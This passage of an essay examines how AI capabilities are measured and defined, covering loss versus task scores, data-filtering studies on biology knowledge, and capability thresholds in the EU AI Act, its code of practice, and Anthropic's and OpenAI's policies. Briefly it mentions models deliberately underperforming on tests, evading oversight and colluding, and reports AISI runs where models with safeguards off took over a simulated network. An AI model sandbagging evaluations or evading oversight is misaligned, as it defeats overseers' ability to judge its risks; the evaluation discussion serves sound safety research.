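Loss also reflects changes too small to affect a test score. If the probability that a model gives to the right answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model will still almost always fail, but its loss on that answer falls by ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. A developer can therefore see progress toward an ability before the model has it. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on single tasks varies considerably from one point in training to the next, particularly in small models, while bits per byte usually changes more smoothly. Rathi and Radford used loss for their smaller models because even the unfiltered ones were too weak for the benchmarks to show whether filtering had worked.

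These are good reasons to measure loss, but they concern how precisely it measures prediction, and the argument works only if loss measures ability. A developer can keep most of the advantages by measuring loss on the right answers to tasks instead of on papers about the subject. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* does this for mathematics, trivia and programming benchmarks that its smaller models can't yet solve. But most tasks accept more than one output, so a model may give low probability to the reference solution and still solve the problem in another way.

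### When the missing text is in the prompt

The third premise fails most clearly when a user gives the model the information it lacks. The main evidence is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest filter, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist biology words, which excluded 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. They trained other models on unfiltered or less strictly filtered data.

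The researchers first had to make it harder to score well on WMDP-Bio without knowing the answers. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers made one version that left out the questions three other language models could answer from the options alone. In another, they gave the model one option at a time and compared the probabilities it assigned to them.

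The filtered models scored no better than chance on this second version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense, and school and college biology. They also withstood attempts to restore the missing knowledge for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

The researchers then wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so although they lacked the facts, they could still read a technical passage, find the relevant part and apply it to a question. The full capability claim is that these models can't answer the questions from memory but can answer them with the source in the prompt. A high loss on biology papers supports only the first part of that claim.

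EleutherAI argues that someone who can find the right passage with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model would add little. This is convincing when a short abstract contains the answer, but less so when a strong model can search hundreds of papers, compare their methods and work out which results apply, because few novices could do that themselves. EleutherAI also sees an advantage for models that run only on a developer's computers, because the developer could filter the training data for everyone and give trusted users a database of the removed material.

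Another safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model so that its internal activity on dangerous texts no longer resembles the original activity. Unlike filtered models, models with this safeguard did badly even when the answer was in the prompt, but further training undid the effect much more easily than it undid the effect of filtering. Combining the two safeguards gave the best results overall, though no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

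The study has two important limits. First, the researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark, only a little above the 46% from choosing the longest answer, so the ability that filtering could remove was fairly modest. Second, the list of banned words came from documents that the makers of WMDP-Bio assembled to accompany it, so the filter and the test covered much the same material. A task based on different documents might have shown more remaining knowledge.

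The method may also work only for knowledge. EleutherAI contrasts its results with studies that filtered out toxic text, where the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. The researchers suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, while a propensity such as rudeness doesn't require any particular knowledge.

### Facts that other texts imply

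A model might also work out a missing fact from the texts that remain. The best-known demonstration is *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of distance and direction between known cities and five places with made-up names such as "City 50337". One of the places was Paris, but no training text identified it, and each statement used a known city at least 2,000 km from the place it described. When the researchers asked which city a name stood for, the model gave the right answer 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions requiring a further step, such as which food people commonly eat there. It did both without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances in the prompt.

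In other experiments, models that had seen only the inputs and outputs of a simple function, such as x + 14, could often write down its definition. Models that had seen only single tosses of a biased coin could identify the bias to some extent, even though telling 70% heads from 80% takes more than 120 tosses. But the models were unreliable on more complicated functions, and poor at recognising that their training examples came from a mixture of two functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

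Treutlein and colleagues thought that 2024 models were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences. The experiments also made the inference unusually easy. Thousands of short statements pointed to the same five places, whereas a filtered collection of web pages would contain scattered hints among billions of unrelated sentences. The 56% is evidence that such inference is possible, but it is a poor guide to how well a current model would do, because both models tested are now far behind the best.

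Later evidence from filtered models is mixed. EleutherAI's models kept their general biology but scored at chance on the missing facts, so at that size they evidently hadn't reconstructed many of them. In grammar experiments that Li and Sreedhar cite, models learned a construction even though researchers had withheld all direct examples of it. Models can also learn from scattered examples that filtering misses. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional quotations in its English training documents.

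Whether a model that lacks the data also lacks the ability probably depends largely on the kind of fact. Nobody can deduce from general principles which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, so a model that never read the report will have to guess. But a good chemist who has forgotten a reaction may be able to derive it, and so might a model that knows enough chemistry and can reason at length. As models get better at reasoning, a filter would have to remove more of the facts that can be derived, along with much of the general science that the developer wanted to keep.

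A model can also gain ability from training after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weights reasoning models released at different times and adjusted for the perplexity of their base models. After the adjustment, scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index still rose over time, 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was much the same whether perplexity was measured on code or on web text, but Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold for closed models. The result concerns general ability, and better training in reasoning can't supply an arbitrary fact about a virus. Still, it means two models with equally high loss may differ a good deal in what they can do with the knowledge they have.

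### Evidence that an ability is absent

The most direct way to address the weaknesses of loss as a measure is to test models on the tasks themselves, in several formats. A model that fails a multiple-choice exam may still be able to explain a procedure, and a model may pass the exam by exploiting the wording of the options. EleutherAI found that training filtered models on deliberately false biology texts often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

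The test also needs a comparison model that passes it. If a model trained on all the data fails too, as Rathi and Radford's smaller ones did, the filtered model's failure can't show that filtering removed anything.

A score at chance leaves more room for knowledge than it seems to. EleutherAI's version without side-by-side options has 1,076 questions, each with four possible answers. If a model scores exactly 25%, the 95% interval is about 2.6 percentage points either way. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest will on average score

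k + (1 − k)/4.

Setting this to 27.6% gives k ≈ 3.5%, or about 37 questions. The remaining knowledge would be of little use if those 37 questions were spread across the benchmark, but they could all concern one procedure. Separate results for each category, with enough questions in each, would reveal such a concentration.

Testers should also repeat the tasks with relevant documents in the prompt, the tools that users will have, and plenty of room to reason. If the model then succeeds, the developer can still say that the model lacks the knowledge, but can no longer say that it is unable to help with the task. To check whether the model can infer missing facts from other texts, a developer could remove some harmless facts by the same method and see whether the model works them out. This would be a safe way to estimate how much dangerous knowledge the model can reconstruct, as long as the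 harmless facts are about as easy to infer as the dangerous ones.

Trying to restore the ability provides another kind of evidence. EleutherAI cites several researchers who argue that if many varied attempts fail, the model probably lacks the internal machinery for the task. But EleutherAI acknowledges that these tests give only a lower bound on the worst case, because somebody may later find a more effective method. This matters most for open-weights models, since a developer can't withdraw released weights when a better method appears.

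## How laws and company thresholds define capabilities

A developer's legal duties can depend on what its model can do. A rule may cover only models that can do many things, or only models that can do one dangerous thing. How the rule defines the capability determines which developers must comply.

### "A wide range of distinct tasks"

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, defines such a model as one that shows "significant generality" and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Unlike Roland and colleagues' informal definition of a capability, this definition includes a standard of quality and a minimum breadth. The article defines 68 terms, but not "competently", "wide" or "distinct".

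Whether two tasks are distinct depends on how finely someone describes them. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of a system whose use could be described as "social media" or "next-token prediction". The first description makes the system look general, but encryption software would then count as even more general. The second makes every language model look like a single-task program. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) warned that the wording proposed at the time might cover even linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. One option it lists is a minimum number of tasks, such as ten. But a pocket calculator could reach ten if two-digit addition, three-digit addition and so on counted as separate tasks.

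The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely mainly on training computation to identify general-purpose models. A model normally counts as one if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The law firm Freshfields notes that this test is only indicative. A model that exceeds the threshold but can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, and a model below the threshold may be if it is versatile enough. Hard cases therefore still depend on the wording of Article 3.

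A recital, one of the Act's explanatory passages, suggests another test, under which models with at least a billion weights, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The two tests can give different results. Training takes roughly 6 × weights × tokens operations, so a model with a billion weights would need about 17 trillion tokens to pass the 10²³ threshold.

### Competence and generality as measurements

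Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose measuring competence and generality directly. The group includes José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers behind the ADeLe scales, and wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, though it doesn't represent the Commission's position. They replace each vague term with a choice that someone can state and check:

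- "Distinct tasks" become four domains: attention and search, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.
- "Competently" becomes an ability level on the ADeLe scales.
- "A wide range" becomes a rule for combining the domains, such as a minimum average or a minimum level in three of the four.

They started from a list of 14 domains and left out ten, including planning, navigation and modelling other minds. They accept that another selection could be just as defensible. They add that a rule can treat tasks as broad domains or as narrow problem types and still cover the same models, as long as it defines "wide range" to match.

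The combining rule matters most for models with uneven levels. A model with levels (6, 6, 6, 1) has an ordinary average of 4.75 but a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values, of 2.67. For the 15 models in the study, the two averages differed by less than 0.15, so the threshold mattered much more than the type of average. The table applies three thresholds to some of the study's results.

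| Model | Average level | General at 3.5 | General at 4.0 | General at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | No | No | No |

Burden and colleagues leave the threshold to the authorities, but they suggest that 4.0 matches what people would intuitively call general-purpose, with GPT-4o as their example. GPT-4o falls just short of 4.0 by their figures, while a much smaller model trained on another model's reasoning passes. Llama 3.2 1B, which would probably qualify under the recital's test, is far below any threshold they consider.

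A level of 4.0 is also a demanding reading of "competently". If the levels were matched to human results as Burden and colleagues suggest, only about one person in 10,000 would get a level 4 item right, so most people wouldn't count as competent at reading or reasoning. In the experiment, the researchers looked at thresholds between 3 and 4 to limit how many models would qualify. That is a reasonable aim for a regulator with a small staff, but it isn't part of what "competent" means.

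The measurements make the disagreement easier to settle. Someone who thinks GPT-4o should count can argue for a threshold of 3.8 instead of 4.0, and everyone can see which other models the lower threshold would include.

### Capabilities defined by comparison

The Act places further duties on providers of the most advanced models because it links "systemic risk" to high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's online text defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded for the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition does not specify a type of task or a fixed level of capability.

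One difficulty is that the standard rises as competing models improve, so a model that hasn't changed may no longer have high-impact capabilities. It can still do everything it could do before, and a dangerous task doesn't become safer because newer models are better at it.

The meaning of "match" is also unclear when profiles differ. Suppose the two most advanced models have levels (5, 2) and (2, 5), and a new model has (5, 1), which matches the best recorded level in the first dimension. If that is enough, a model that is excellent at one thing and poor at everything else has high-impact capabilities. If a model must match the best level in both dimensions, neither of the two most advanced models qualifies.

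Here too the law relies on computing power, and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice criticised this threshold in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider thresholds based on capabilities.

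In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) describe one such threshold. They combine scores on up to six benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into a weighted sum, with weights from a method related to factor analysis. A model has high-impact capabilities if its sum reaches that of a reference model, such as GPT-4o, which they use as an illustration. To save effort, evaluators can skip the remaining benchmarks if a model does poorly on individual ones. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months.

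This is practical because developers already run most of these benchmarks, and the scores correlate so strongly that one sum captures much of how models differ. But the sum measures general strength, so a model with average scores and exceptional knowledge of virology would stay below the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues caution that programming benchmarks would be useless for assessing biology.

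### Capabilities and propensities in the EU code

The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the Act. It lists possible sources of systemic risk. The first list has 14 capabilities, including offensive hacking, long-term planning and evading human oversight, and the second has 10 propensities, including discriminatory bias and "colluding" with other models. Deception appears on the first list as an ability and on the second as a tendency. A third list covers affordances, such as access to tools, and circumstances, such as the number of users.

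Some entries are debatable. The code classes "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, but a model that gets a sum right only half the time usually lacks part of the ability to add. The code also classes using tools as a capability and having access to them as an affordance. This distinction is sound because a tester can add or remove a model's access to a terminal without changing its weights.

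Companies that sign the code define risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. For the main risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, the tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities. The definition of a tier may also include propensities, but can't rely on them alone. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the company decides in advance what it will do when a model reaches that tier.

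The code also requires testers to elicit capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse the model could, and to allow for models that deliberately underperform. Its definition of "model" normally includes versions with few or no safeguards, so a company can't move a model to a lower tier by training it to refuse. Removing dangerous knowledge from the weights could lower the tier, but probably not if the company kept a version that still had it. A GRAM model with its virology module switched off would be one version of a model whose most capable version has every module on.

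Another study for the Joint Research Centre, *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, suggests a further legal use for capability profiles. When a company modifies somebody else's model, regulators need to know whether the result counts as a new model, which would bring its own legal duties. One proposed way to decide is to measure how much the model's capability profile has changed.

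### The OECD's public profile

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, publishes a capability profile for governments and the public. The OECD indicators have nine scales, from language to robotic intelligence, each with five levels. Experts described each level and placed existing systems on the scales by reviewing benchmarks and examples. The indicators impose no duties. The table shows four of the scales.

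| Scale | Placement of language models |
|---|---|
| Language | About level 3 |
| Social interaction | Level 2 (ChatGPT 4o) |
| Problem solving | Level 3 for understanding everyday wording, closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem solved |
| Creativity | Up to level 3 |

The placements are far out of date because they describe systems of GPT-4o's generation. The descriptions of the levels are easy to understand and should stay useful for longer. In problem solving, a level 2 system can solve a physics problem stated in the usual technical terms, a level 3 system can solve one stated in everyday words, and a level 4 system has to identify a problem without being told there is one.

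Each level combines several dimensions, which don't always rise together. Sony's robot dog AIBO and ChatGPT 4o are both at level 2 for social interaction. AIBO has a body and a basic identity, which ChatGPT 4o lacks, but is worse at solving social problems. Two systems at the same level may therefore have few abilities in common. Some descriptions concern how developers build a system rather than what it can do. Level 4 in language, for example, requires that developers can release major new versions without significant changes to the architecture.

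### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons

Several AI companies have written their own capability thresholds. Under these thresholds, if a model can do a certain thing, the company must add certain protections before releasing it.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The threshold concerns what a person can do with a model, so it specifies the user as well as the task. It does not specify how much help is "significant".

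The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier version focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer version requires that a model be able to in effect replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this change a clarification.

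The change looks larger than that, because the old wording concerns how much a model helps a team that already has experts, while the new wording concerns how the model itself compares with the best experts in the world. A model that made a capable team much faster but could not replace its leading scientist would meet the old description but not the new one. Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 under the newer policy and judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The second finding might have been enough to cross the threshold under the older wording.

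In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1. A company can treat a model this way, and apply the protections, without proving that novices could succeed. This is sensible when proof would require a trial like Hong and colleagues' with far more dangerous materials. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

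The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 also puts less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, notes on the company's evaluations. This avoids treating two nearly identical models very differently, but outsiders have a harder time telling when the company has broken its own rule.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level and a simulated network

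A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level "with the right tools and access", and that the company had strengthened its protections as a result. The security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the highest category, "Elite".

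The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides further evidence. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both models took over a simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The network was well protected, and AISI had not deliberately added a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

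The stated conditions are part of this finding:

- **The models' safeguards were off.** The result describes what someone who stole the weights or got past the safeguards could do, and not what an ordinary customer could do.
- **Nobody was defending the network.** A real company might notice the attack and cut it off. AISI had earlier noted that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that a model lost nothing by setting off alerts.
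- **A setup error gave the models extra access at the start.** The runs are therefore weaker evidence about breaking in from outside than about what a model can do once it has some access.

"Every completed run" is a condition too, since it excludes runs that stopped early. The strength of the claim also depends on the number of completed runs. For example, ten successes in ten runs would be compatible at 95% confidence with a true success rate as low as 74%.

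AISI concludes that the result supports the Critical rating for both models. This seems right for the second way of reaching that rating, through new attacks on well-protected targets. The result is weaker evidence for the first way, because one simulated network isn't "many" real systems. Turning off the safeguards doesn't weaken the case, since the threshold concerns what the model can do, even if the product blocks it. The lack of defenders in the test is a more serious limitation, because many real targets have them.

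An attacker may not need such high reliability. In an earlier test, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on an easier network in 3 of 10 attempts. That is below the 50% standard for an ability level, but five independent attempts at that rate would have an 83% chance of at least one success, provided the failures didn't alert anyone.

### Naming task types or setting broad levels

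Companies generally base their thresholds on a dangerous type of task, while the AI Act bases its definitions on breadth, overall strength or computing power.

The argument for naming types of task in a rule is that they are closely related to the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Writing excellent poetry and proving theorems don't make a model more dangerous to a power station unless it can also break into computers. Naming tasks also gives developers a reason to shape a model's capability profile. If a company filters virology out of its training data, a rule about biological weapons can take that into account, but the number of training operations hardly changes.

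The main objection is that a list covers only the dangers its writers thought of. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) stresses that general-purpose models can perform tasks for which nobody specifically trained them, so no list of their tasks can be complete. Whoever writes the list can also define a task so narrowly that no model meets the definition, and the dispute over CB-2 shows how much can depend on one phrase. A broad level also covers unforeseen tasks and takes less work to check. A developer can calculate the computing power before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

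Broad levels work as warnings because abilities are strongly correlated, so a generally strong model is likely to be strong at dangerous tasks too. They fail for models that don't fit this pattern. For example, a small model trained mainly on biology might be trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations and score poorly on general benchmarks, yet still be better at designing a virus than much larger models.

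The EU combines the two approaches. A broad measure determines which providers have extra duties, and the code then requires those providers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This is sensible because a broad measure is good enough for deciding who should run expensive tests, while deciding to restrict a model requires evidence about particular tasks. But providers only have to assess the four risks for models that the broad measure covers, so the rules would probably miss the small biology model.
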